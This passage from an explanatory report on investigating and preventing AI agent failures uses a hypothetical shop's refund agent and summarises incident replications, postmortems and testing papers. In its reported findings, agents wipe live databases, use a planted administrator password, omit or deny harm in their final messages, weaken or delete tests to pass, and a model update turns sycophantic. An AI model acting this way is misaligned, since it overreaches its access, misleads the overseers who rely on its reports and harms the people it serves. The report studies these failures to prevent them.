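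The registry is useful for finding gaps in a test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a security benchmark whose 1,054 cases all contain an attacker's instruction. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still make the same kinds of mistakes. The registry is less useful for finding the causes of those failures, because public sources had too little detail for the team to record which tools any of the agents could use.

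### Rebuilding an incident without its suspected cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat an incident report as a claim about cause and test it by experiment. (They are not the group that studied leaks in web searches.) Their system, ROGUE-AI, builds two offline copies of the situation. One contains the hazard that the report blames, while the other, a matched control, lacks only that hazard. Agents attempt the same task in both, and a program checks the final state of the files, databases or accounts for harm. The difference between the two harm rates estimates the hazard's effect:

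effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

In the Replit rebuild, a user reports a broken search during a code freeze. The app's automated tests use the live database and start by recreating a table, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

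Wang and colleagues started with 253 incidents and had language-model agents check each report against the most detailed source available. The agents corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The agents then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Before testing any model, the system checks that a deliberately reckless program causes harm in the incident copy and none in the control. A model from a different company reviews each replication.

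Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran three times in each condition. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, a figure that combines three kinds of success:

| When the harm first occurred | Replications |
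|---|---|
| In the main runs, with a current model | 57 |
| Later, with an older or weaker model and no change to the rebuild | 23 |
| Later, after changes such as more turns or a missing product detail | 16 |
| Never | 12 |

The first three rows account for 96 of the 108 replications, or 89%. Current models reproduced only 53% in the main runs, and a single harmful run was enough to count. The difference from the control was statistically clear in 32 replications. The 89% therefore measures how often Wang and colleagues could make the reported harm happen, not how often the reports had identified the right cause.

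A rebuild is made without the company's logs, so it may test a different event from the one that occurred. In the Medicare rebuild, agents entered a restricted area with a sign-in saved in the browser in 14 of 15 incident runs. According to Bot Mutiny, the real agent used no account, so the result shows that agents will use a saved sign-in but does not explain the Medicare incident. No model reproduced the cloud version of the Terraform deletion, and Wang and colleagues note that reports of such deletions include little about the session before the harmful command. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without access to the first versions, the two sets of rebuilds matched on only six.

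The models also differed on some incidents. GPT-5.6-luna did not wipe the Replit records in any of 60 additional runs. A company that tested only that model might conclude that the shared database was harmless.

Of 72 incidents in the collection that did real harm, 62 had no attacker. The agent usually acted on the wrong target, such as a live database, or took a drastic step that didn't require approval. Two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Researchers had demonstrated 89 attacks on products, and 76 of them used prompt injection. People may report accidents more readily than attacks, so these numbers don't show how common either is.

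Wang and colleagues then tested ways to prevent harm. In the replications where each model had failed most often, they added a note after every tool result describing the hazard, for example that the tests would delete the live database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. Repeating the existing rule in the user's message left harm at 67% to 80%. So if the refund agent ignores its $100 limit, repeating the limit may do little.

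### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

A company that investigates its own failure can see the logs and the exact versions in use. Anthropic has published two such investigations. They concern the model service and the harness, but one of the faults was a written instruction similar to a line in an agent procedure.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults from August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the system drop the most probable next token. Anthropic had tested with benchmarks, spot checks and small trial groups before release. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy, and that they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

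The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected answer were wrong, a test with one request per question would lose only 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for chance. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Complaints rose, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise with the change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

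Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Its tests had found a slight loss of quality, so they did not miss the effect, but users cared about it more than Anthropic had expected.
- A change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, instead cleared it on every later turn. Claude then forgot why it had taken earlier steps. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.
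- An added instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing found no regressions. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

The idle-session bug would also get past the shop's evaluation, which starts every run from a clean copy and never waits an hour. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug at first because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. It took more than a week to confirm the cause.

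The evidence about the word limit is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations or runs it used, so the 3% drop could be due to chance, though this is less likely because both models dropped. Anthropic also says the instruction lowered performance in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might be harmless in a different prompt.

Each of the three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The shop could face the same problem if its billing tool, model and instructions changed in the same month.

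### An investigation in order

Suppose the shop's agent sends a customer $4,000 for a $40 kettle. That week, the vendor updated the billing tool, the provider replaced the model and an employee shortened the instructions. The shop could investigate in six steps:

1. Contain the harm. The shop withdraws the agent's billing credential and has staff issue refunds. Staff should also do the cleanup, since Grigorev's agent did its worst damage while cleaning up an earlier mistake. Nobody should edit the procedure yet, because an edit could hide the fault.
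2. Save the trace and all versions. This includes the instructions, script, model, harness settings, tool descriptions and permissions, along with the order data and the billing system's own records. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the shop should note that it can no longer test it.
3. Reproduce the failure. The shop runs the same request in an isolated copy, with the versions the customer's request met and a mock billing tool that behaves like the live one. If the failure came late in a long session, the shop can restart from the saved context just before the harmful step.
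4. Change one factor at a time. The shop restores the old billing tool but keeps the new model and instructions. It then puts the new tool back and restores the old model, and finally does the same with the instructions.
5. Repeat every condition. The agent may sometimes notice that $4,000 is too much for a kettle, so a single correct refund doesn't prove that the shop has found the cause.
6. Check why the evaluation missed it. The shop reruns its original evaluation with the fault present. If the procedure still passes, the cases may not include this kind of refund, the grader may not check the amount, or the mock tool may still behave like the old one. The shop can then turn the failure into a permanent test case.

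The agent's own explanation can't replace the saved evidence. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened. In 77 of the 136 ROGUE-AI runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested mostly small models and found that in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns.

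### How many repetitions are enough

Suppose the agent overpays in 5 of 15 runs with the new billing tool and in none of 15 with the old one. If the tool made no difference, the five failures would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 30 runs. The chance that all five would fall in the 15 runs with the new tool is:

15/30 × 14/29 × 13/28 × 12/27 × 11/26 = 0.021

This is the p-value from a one-sided Fisher's exact test, the test Wang and colleagues use. For two failures against none, it is 15/30 × 14/29 = 0.24. If the tool made no difference, a split this uneven in the same direction would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the shop shouldn't blame the tool yet.

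With 15 runs of each version and no failures in the control, the other version must fail at least four times for p to fall below 0.05. With three runs of each, p is exactly 0.05 even if the other version fails every time and the control never fails.

Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If the new tool causes overpayment 10% of the time and the old one never does, 15 runs of each have about a 6% chance of producing those four failures. About 66 runs of each would give the shop an 80% chance of a significant result. Testing several possible causes also requires a stricter significance threshold, as it did in Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons.

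Rerunning a failed step can also show that the failure had no particular trigger. Wang and colleagues returned 208 harmful runs to their first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times. They classed 14 runs as rare slips because the model usually chose differently with nothing changed. In 118 runs, a single change, such as removing pressure from the task or adding a warning, at least halved the rate of harm.

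### Matching causes to tests

The shop can use the trace and the timing of the failures to decide which causes to test first.

| Suspected cause | Telltale sign | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The same case sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails with identical versions | Repeat it unchanged and compare the failure rate with the rate before release |
| Leaked answers | The agent does worse on new cases, or a trace shows it opening an answer | Close the leak and rerun the same cases |
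| Selection bias | The score falls on the first fresh cases although nothing has changed | Run the chosen version on a held-out set under the original conditions |
| Grading error | Runs marked as passes contain wrong amounts or lack approvals | Have a person regrade a sample against the billing records |
| Different mix of tasks | Each slice succeeds as often as before, but the average has fallen | Recalculate the test average with each slice's share of live requests |
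| Rare severe slice | The success rate is steady, but a few failures cause most of the losses | Run many cases from that slice alone |
| Changed tool or data | Failures begin soon after a vendor's update | Run the same cases with the old and new versions, keeping the model fixed |
| Changed model or harness | Failures begin after an update and also affect unrelated tasks | Change only the model or harness, and test with and without the procedure |
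| Faulty or misused procedure | The agent opens the wrong procedure or follows a rule that doesn't fit the case | Compare no procedure, the description alone and the full procedure |
| Too little permission | Tools reject calls and the agent tries workarounds | Add the missing permission in a test copy |
| Too much permission | An action that nobody authorised goes through | Use the live credential to try a $101 refund to the shop's own card |
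| Recognition of the test | Test traces mention an evaluation and live traces do not | Remove the signs of a test and keep the task the same |

A failure can have several causes. PocketOS lost access to its data because the agent chose to delete a volume, the token allowed it, Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, and the backups were on the same volume. Changing any one of these could have prevented the loss or made it easy to undo, so an investigator who tests them separately will find more than one cause. PocketOS had more control over the token than over the model's judgement.

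Testing one factor at a time can also miss causes when either one is enough to produce the failure. If the new billing tool and the shortened instructions can each lead to the $4,000 refund, undoing only one change will not stop the overpayments, and the shop might wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. It should undo both, confirm that the failure stops, and then reintroduce the changes one at a time.

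## Rollback and what it can restore

An investigator can undo a change in a test copy to see whether it caused a failure. A company may also roll back its live system before anyone knows the cause. The rollback can make the shop's agent handle the next refund as it did last month, but it doesn't reverse the refunds the agent has already sent.

### Recording the parts together

The refund agent's behaviour depends on at least six things, all of which may change between releases. The details here are invented.

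| Part | May release | June release |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and script | Version 12, which sends amounts in cents | Version 13, which sends amounts in dollars |
| Model | Version dated 2 March | Version dated 20 May |
| Harness settings | Stop after 20 steps | Stop after 40 steps |
| Billing tool | Takes cents | Takes dollars |
| Credential | Refunds up to $100 | Refunds of any amount |
| Order data and returns policy | Backup from 31 May | Backup from 30 June |

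Suppose the shop has trouble in June and restores only version 12 of the instructions and script. The script sends 4000 for a $40 refund, and the billing tool pays $4,000. The May credential would have blocked the payment, but the shop did not restore that credential. Separate version histories for each part would not show that version 12 had only ever worked with the May tool. For each release, the shop needs one record that lists all the parts it tested together.

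*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry for a robot's software modules. Each entry includes the module's previous version, interface, permissions, test results and rollback history. After a rollback, the system also records what triggered it, how long it took and whether it worked.

### Undoing what the agent did

Returning to an old version changes future runs but doesn't repair the effects of past ones. How fully those effects can be repaired depends on the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the agent or person doing the repair must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts actions into five classes, shown here with examples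 from the shop.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No effect | The agent looks up an order |
| Restorable | It rewrites an internal note, and the shop has the old text |
| Compensable | It books a courier that the shop can cancel for $5 |
| Hard to recover | It refunds $4,000 instead of $40, and the shop has to ask for the money back |
| Irreversible | It emails one customer's address to another |

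Which class a tool belongs in is often a matter of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 real tools. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels. Most of the other ratings put the tool in a less reversible class.

Even when a change can be undone, undoing it can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi followed an agent's edit to a file with another person's edit, then restored the whole file from a copy saved before both. This erased the second person's work every time. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since. The database then matched its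 original state exactly, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed. If the shop restores last night's order database, it loses this morning's orders in the same way.

A payment or a message needs a compensating action, which makes up for the first action without erasing it. The idea comes from the saga, a database method that splits a long transaction into steps and gives each step an operation that reverses its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) applies it to agents. The paper's software logs every tool call and pairs tools such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". If a later step fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and passes each booking's confirmation number to the cancellation tool.

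In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed all three runs, even with instructions on how to recover, while RAC succeeded in two of three. With GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to show how reliable RAC is, but the failures show that even a dedicated recovery system can leave bookings uncancelled. RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating tool, so it would treat sending an email as harmless if there were no "unsend" tool.

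Restarting an agent from an earlier point in a task can add to the damage. If a shop returns its agent's context to a point before a refund, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists such duplicate actions among the known failures of long-running agents, and found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together and keeps information from the failed attempt. This works for files in a sandbox, but it does not reverse a payment made through a bank.

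### Releasing in stages

A bad release is easier to undo if few customers have received it. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google's reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs, because some appear only in live use. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes giving a change to a small part of the service, the canary, and comparing that part with the rest, the control. If the canary receives 5% of requests and fails on 20% of those, the fault affects 1% of all requests. Google advises running one canary at a time and warns against replacing the whole system and comparing results before and after the change. In the shop, such a comparison might make problems caused by a holiday sale look like faults in a new procedure.

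The shop can also run the new procedure in shadow first, where it receives live requests and drafts refunds while the old one handles the customers. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, shadow runs found 40% of the regressions caught before activation, and isolated tests had missed all of those.

Small trials often miss rare faults. Suppose the new procedure overpays on 1 request in 1,000. The chance that a trial of 500 requests contains no overpayment is:

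0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61

By the 3/n rule, the canary needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of at least one overpayment. A shop that handles 200 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the canary would take 50 days to reach 500 requests and 300 days to reach 3,000. Someone also has to notice the overpayment. If staff check a random tenth of the refunds and no customer reports the mistake, a 3,000-request trial has only a 26% chance of revealing the fault. For rare, expensive failures, the shop would do better to test large refunds heavily before release and cap the credential at $100 during the trial.

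The shop should also decide in advance what will stop the release. One unapproved refund above $100 could be enough. Ordinary failures need a threshold, because the old procedure sometimes fails too. Suppose it fails on 12% of requests. A rule that stops the release if the canary fails on at least 19 of its first 100 requests would wrongly stop an equally good new procedure about 3% of the time. If the new procedure failed twice as often as the old one, the rule would stop it about 90% of the time.

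No threshold helps if the trial measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in offline tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a tendency to please users by flattering them or endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

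OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was noticeably more sycophantic. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, then on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have together caused the problem. Because OpenAI still had the old version, it could go back without first working out which changes were responsible. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes planned changes to training and system prompts. None of these measures could undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

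### Rollback after conditions change

OpenAI returned to the previous version because the new one was bad. Qin and colleagues tested rollback when a new version has problems because its surroundings change. They simulated a robot arm with separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. After activating a new module, they added sensor noise, shifted the distribution of objects, delayed the arm's movements, or did all three at once. A monitor checked for problems and could trigger a return to the previous module.

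They made 12 rollback attempts for each of these four kinds of drift and repeated all 48 with five random seeds. On average, 79.6% of the attempts succeeded, or about 191 of 240. The success rates for the four kinds ranged from 78.3% to 81.7%, too narrow a range to rank them.

Success here means the system returned to a safe, operational state. The arm could meet that definition and still drop more objects than it did before the drift. Qin and colleagues say only that task success "partially recovers" after rollback, without giving a figure or a reason. The recovery is probably partial because restoring the old module does not remove the noise or the delay. The shop would have the same problem if it restored its May instructions while the vendor's new billing tool stayed in place.

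The 79.6% may also be optimistic for physical robots, because the simulator can restore a state instantly, while a real arm may be holding something. Qin and colleagues recommend checking before release that the old version can still be restored. They estimate from existing logs, not a separate experiment, that skipping this check would cut the success rate to 58.3%.

### Database features that reversed the damage

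How much data a rollback can restore depends largely on what the database saved before the mistake. Kaya and colleagues measured this by running 22 scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table, on four relational databases, skipping any that did not apply. They also tested four small open models as live agents, giving them 12 tasks on nine databases. Eight of the tasks, including one to free disk space, had a hidden hazard. They ran each task in three wordings with three random seeds each, for a total of 432 trials per database in its default setup.

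Every fiftieth live row was protected, and a trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected row was still missing or wrongly altered after the database ran its own recovery. The table shows five of the nine databases.

| Database | What the default setup could undo | Trials with loss before recovery | Trials with permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Emptying or dropping a table, from an automatic snapshot | 62 | 0 |
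| ClickHouse | Dropping a table, for eight minutes | 68 | 17 |
| PostgreSQL | Nothing after a change was final | 59 | 59 |
| MySQL | Nothing after a change was final | 66 | 66 |
| SQLite | Nothing after a change was final | 67 | 67 |

The ClickHouse result leaves out one trial that Kaya and colleagues could not replay exactly. They added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing their first results. They ran it seconds after each mistake, but a company that noticed a dropped ClickHouse table an hour later would be too late to recover it. Cassandra's snapshots don't cover changes to individual rows. The MySQL figure may be too high for an ordinary installation, because the experiment deleted the change log that might have allowed recovery.

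In the scripted tests, PostgreSQL and SQLite had one advantage because they could restore a dropped table if the agent cancelled the transaction before it became final. MySQL and its close relative MariaDB made the drop final immediately.

A basic backup made much more difference. Without one, 15 to 18 of the scripted mistakes caused permanent loss on each of the four relational databases, but none did with the minimum backup each vendor documents. This confirms that the vendors' instructions work, but nobody had added legitimate data between the backup and the mistake, so the test did not measure how much later work a restore would lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore. A company that restores only its tables could leave such an account in place.

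### When there is no way back

An agent can delete the backup itself, so a backup protects against the agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. In Kaya and colleagues' default setups, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the only thing lost was a backup copy stored beside the live data. In 154 of those 215, the user had asked the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. PocketOS also kept its backups beside its live data.

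The old model may also be unavailable. The search company Tursio had to move its prompts to another model when the provider retired GPT-4-32k. Although the shop can save its own instructions indefinitely, it can't keep a copy of a model that runs only on a provider's servers. Even with every file saved, the May release won't work if the billing vendor stops accepting amounts in cents.

When the shop can't go back, or doesn't yet know whether it should, it has three other options.

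Narrowing the agent's permissions takes effect quickly and needs no diagnosis, but Kaya and colleagues' results show that it helps only if it removes the operation that does the damage. On the Valkey database, most losses came from commands that empty whole databases, and blocking those commands cut the number of trials that lost original rows from 48 to 0. On PostgreSQL, restricted agents could no longer drop tables but could still delete rows, and the number of trials with losses stayed at 21. In the task about disk space, agents that were denied the faster command sometimes deleted the rows instead. The agent must also have no access to broader credentials. Across the main restricted trials, 106 agents saw an administrator's password planted by the researchers, and 24 used it.

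The shop can turn the agent off for one slice of requests and leave it running for the rest. In the furniture example, nearly all of the expected loss came from refunds above $100. Sending those to staff would reduce the loss from the agent's mistakes from about $40 per request to 8 cents, but staff would have to handle a fifth of all requests. The billing tool should enforce the limit, since the agent may get the amount wrong.

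Finally, the shop can fix forward, which means repairing the new version instead of returning to the old one. According to Google's chapter, finding a defect, patching it and deploying the patch during an outage will almost certainly prolong the harm to users. A hurried fix can also break something else. But fixing forward is the only lasting repair if the old version no longer works, and it is sometimes the faster first step, as with OpenAI's change to its system prompt.

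These options work well together. If the June release starts overpaying, the shop can cap the credential at $100 within minutes and send larger refunds to staff. It can then check whether the vendor still supports the May billing tool. If so, the shop can restore the whole May release. If not, it has to repair the June script while the cap limits each mistake to $100.

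## Turning failures into permanent test cases

Even after the shop caps the credential and repairs the script, a later edit could bring the overpayment back. The shop can guard against this by turning the failure into a retained failure case, a repeatable test that every later version of the procedure must pass.

### From a refund failure to a test

Suppose the investigation found that the $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle came from a script that still sent cents after the billing tool had switched to dollars. The trace of that run has 30 messages and tool calls, and it includes the customer's name, address and card number.

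The shop starts by shortening the trace, which it can do with delta debugging. *SkillReducer* (2026), which applies the method to skill descriptions, describes it as splitting a failing input into halves, testing each half and discarding whatever the failure does not need. Messages about delivery times can go, but the order and the refund request have to stay. The shop also needs a precise definition of the failure. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating old COBOL programs, warns that cutting by "pass" and "fail" alone can keep a failure while ignoring its cause. If the shop deletes the order number, the agent still fails, but only because it can't find the order. The shop should therefore define the failure as the billing system recording a payment of $4,000.

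Next, the shop replaces the personal details with invented ones and keeps everything that affects the result, such as the $40 price. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) removes sensitive values while recording a run, before storing anything.

The test also has to recreate the conditions of the failure, so it needs the order database from just before the refund, a mock billing tool that reads amounts as dollars, and a credential with no payment limit. If the credential had a $100 cap, the tool would reject the $4,000 payment and hide the script's fault.

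A test can replay some steps from the recording, but it has to run the repaired part again. Chawla and Koul's software lets a developer choose which model and tool calls return their recorded results and which run again with new code. They tried it on six small incidents with simulated models, including one in which the refund amount came from the order number. When the tests replayed every step, both the faulty and the repaired code failed, because the repaired tool never ran. Tests that ran the tool again gave the correct result on all six. If the shop repaired only the script, it can replay the model's recorded choices, but if it changed the instructions, it has to run the model again too.

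A person should then work out the expected result from the order and the returns policy. Letting a language model infer it from what the procedure does is risky. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past code changes and had a model write tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would have flagged a fix as an error. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. These rates may differ elsewhere, because the projects' own tests had missed the planted faults and the model revised each test until the test passed or the attempts ran out. But a model that reads the kettle trace could make the same mistake and record $4,000 as the correct refund.

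The shop adds a matched control, as ROGUE-AI did for its rebuilt incidents. The control is the same request with a billing tool that still takes cents. The old script should overpay with the new tool and pay the correct $40 in the control. If it fails in both, the test is detecting something other than the change of unit.

The shop also adds a few reworded requests and a case in which $4,000 is the right amount, such as an approved refund for a sofa. Without that case, a procedure that refused every large refund would pass.

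Finally, the shop sets a severity. An overpayment is critical and blocks the release, while a badly worded confirmation might only produce a warning.

### Confirming that the test works

The old version should fail the test and the repaired one should pass, but one run of each is not enough. If the old version overpays a third of the time, it will pass three runs in a row about 30% of the time without any repair, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. With eight runs, the chance that it passes them all falls to about 4%.

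In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), none of 27 accepted skill edits made a previously solved task fail consistently, but eight led to at least one failure on a task that had been reliable. A single run could have missed all of these failures, though some may be due to chance. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too few runs to decide. In its example, a suite of 50 scenarios run 100 times each requires 5,000 runs for every check.

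*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a test that passes 85% to 95% of the time as unreliable but acceptable. That may be reasonable for a test of tone, but not for one in which each failure costs the shop $3,960.

### Outcomes, steps and forbidden actions

A retained case can contain three kinds of check, and each misses something that another can catch.

| Check | In the kettle case | What it misses on its own |
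|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The billing system records one $40 refund to the original card | The agent never confirmed the customer's identity |
| Steps | The agent confirms identity before it calls the billing tool | The amount is wrong |
| Forbidden actions | The agent makes no payment above $100 without approval | The agent does nothing at all |

In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) measured how much outcome checks miss by running two IBM skills that divide a company's revenue and costs among its software applications. The final figures were right in 175 of 240 runs, but 162 of those 175 failed at least one other check, such as whether the agent read stored data back before using it.

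Some of the 162 runs may not have been defective. Vo and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, and they note that some deviations may be harmless alternatives. Anthropic argues that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls is usually too rigid, because agents find valid approaches that the test's designer did not foresee. The shop should therefore require a step only if skipping it can do harm that the final state does not show. For example, it should require the agent to confirm identity, but not to look up the order before the returns policy.

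### Letting old tests decide on new edits

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) automates the use of such tests for skills that a language model keeps rewriting. The system stores up to 64 past runs of each skill, both successes and failures, and a model turns them into eight tests using the same three kinds of check. A program decides the result where it can. Otherwise, five votes from language models decide it.

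When a rewriting method proposes an edit, the system runs the skill's tests and does one of three things:

- It accepts the edit if every test passes.
- It rejects the edit at once if more than half of the tests fail on critical checks.
- In all other cases, it returns the edit for repair, with the failing input and the broken rule. After three unsuccessful repairs, the old version stays.

A single failed test is enough to keep an edit out. The severity label affects only whether the edit gets a chance at repair.

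Yi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented skill that searches documents. The accepted version removes duplicate passages, then ranks the rest. An edit improves the ranking method but accidentally drops the step that removes duplicates. Suppose a search returns passages A, A, A, B and C, the answer is in C, and the agent reads the top three. With the accepted version, the agent reads A, B and C, but with the edited version it may read A three times and miss the answer.

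The edited version answers correctly on searches without duplicates, so outcome checks can pass. A check on the steps fails because the edited version doesn't remove duplicates before ranking. If that is the only failure among eight tests, the edit goes to repair. The model restores the missing step, keeps the better ranking method and runs the same eight tests again.

The system was tested with four methods of rewriting skills on three benchmarks. Across the 12 combinations, it raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points after a long series of edits, but lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. In the default setting, it added about 14% to the running time.

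Keeping the tests seems to matter mainly because it saves computation. With the same budget, writing new tests for every edit led to a loss of 8.9 points on old tasks, compared with 7.3 for kept tests. Without a budget limit, the loss with new tests was slightly smaller, at 7.1 points, but the added running time rose to 23.1%.

Keeping the tests unchanged during a repair matters more. Among edits accepted after repair, 9% worsened performance on old tasks when the tests stayed frozen, compared with 24% when a model that could see the edit wrote new tests. Most edits needed no repair, so the difference among all accepted edits was smaller (6.0% versus 8.9%). *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an extreme form of the problem, in which agents weakened or deleted tests to pass.

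Skills checked by Self-Regression-Test also handled rewording better, passing 90.3% of reworded tests that the system had not used, compared with 71.0% for skills checked by exact comparison with saved answers. On the tests that each method had used, exact comparison was slightly ahead, 97.2% to 96.1%. On other old tasks, Self-Regression-Test had a smaller advantage, 59.0% to 52.8%.

Results are weaker for edits written by people. Yi and colleagues applied the system to 204 past changes in a public collection of skills, 23 of which had broken something that later needed fixing. The system would have rejected seven of the 23, sent four for repair, and accepted the other 12 unchanged.

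The system is also weak on actions that can't be undone. It missed 47% of 60 planted faults in which an edit made the agent send something out before checking it. A refund can't be undone either, so the shop still needs a limit on the credential.

### A bound on what an accepted edit can lose

Yi and colleagues derive a limit on how much an accepted edit can harm old tasks. An old task is covered if an edit that passes the tests cannot lower its score, and C is the share of the n old tasks that are covered. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, and d is its score before the edit minus its score after.

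For a covered task, d ≤ 0. For an uncovered task, d ≤ 1, because a score cannot fall by more than 1. Adding up d over all the tasks gives at most the number of uncovered tasks, so:

average loss ≤ (number of uncovered tasks) / n = 1 − C

If the shop has 200 old tasks and its tests cover 172, C is 0.86 and the average loss is at most 0.14, or 14 points. The bound depends on four assumptions:

- The checks are sound, so a pass really does mean that covered tasks keep their scores. If a covered task can get worse with probability up to ε despite a pass, the bound on the expected loss becomes (1 − C) + εC. With ε = 0.04, that is 17.4 points.
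- Only one skill changes at a time. In 180 trials that changed two skills with a shared component, separate tests for each skill let at least one of them break 28.8% of the time. Adding a joint test reduced this to 18.4%.
- Every old task counts equally. The shop's 28 uncovered tasks could include every refund above $5,000.
- Someone knows C. In their experiments, Yi and colleagues counted a task as covered if it resembled one of the tests, which guarantees nothing.

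The paper's data show how much the last assumption matters. After an accepted edit, 4.0% of the tasks counted as covered got worse, compared with 18% of the others. Coverage helped, but because covered tasks made up 86% of the total, they still accounted for 58% of the loss, whereas the simple bound assumes they contribute none.

The bound also holds over a series of edits if the same tasks stay covered. However, Self-Regression-Test rewrites its tests every 50 rounds, and by the end of the experiment, 22% of the groups of behaviour it initially protected were no longer covered. Carrying the critical tests over at each rewrite reduced this to 9%.

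### Revising a procedure from failed support cases

A developer can also use failures to decide what to change in a procedure. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, April 2026) automated this for technical support at Alibaba Cloud. A language model compares the agent's reply with a human expert's and flags mismatches. Other steps sort the failures into missing knowledge, poor use of tools, badly chosen questions and poor style, then trace them to particular passages in the skill and rewrite those passages.

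In one case, a customer asked whether a signed link would open a private file. The human expert answered that it would. The agent instead asked for error codes because the skill did not explain how signed links work. The revision plan added the missing fact.

Liu and colleagues used 1,883 support tickets from five product areas. They sorted each area's tickets by date, used the first three quarters for three rounds of revision and held out the last quarter. After the third round, the share of replies consistent with the expert's rose by 11.0 points for skills written by experts, 9.2 for skills generated from company records and 11.6 for generic ones. The revised skills also beat the company's older support system by 13.8 points.

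These results come from replaying past tickets, not from live use, where a support engineer reviews each reply before the customer sees it. The held-out tickets came after those used for revision, so the gains suggest that repairs based on past failures help with later requests. But the scores measure agreement with a human reply, not whether the customer's problem was solved. The same kind of model judge picked the failures and scored the results, so revisions that suited the judge without improving the replies would also have raised the score, though the judge agreed with human experts on more than 90% of a sample.

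Failures due to missing knowledge stopped falling after the first round. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to experts who gave contradictory answers to similar tickets and left out their reasoning. More rounds of revision on the same records would not supply that reasoning.

### Why a pass on old failures is not a success rate

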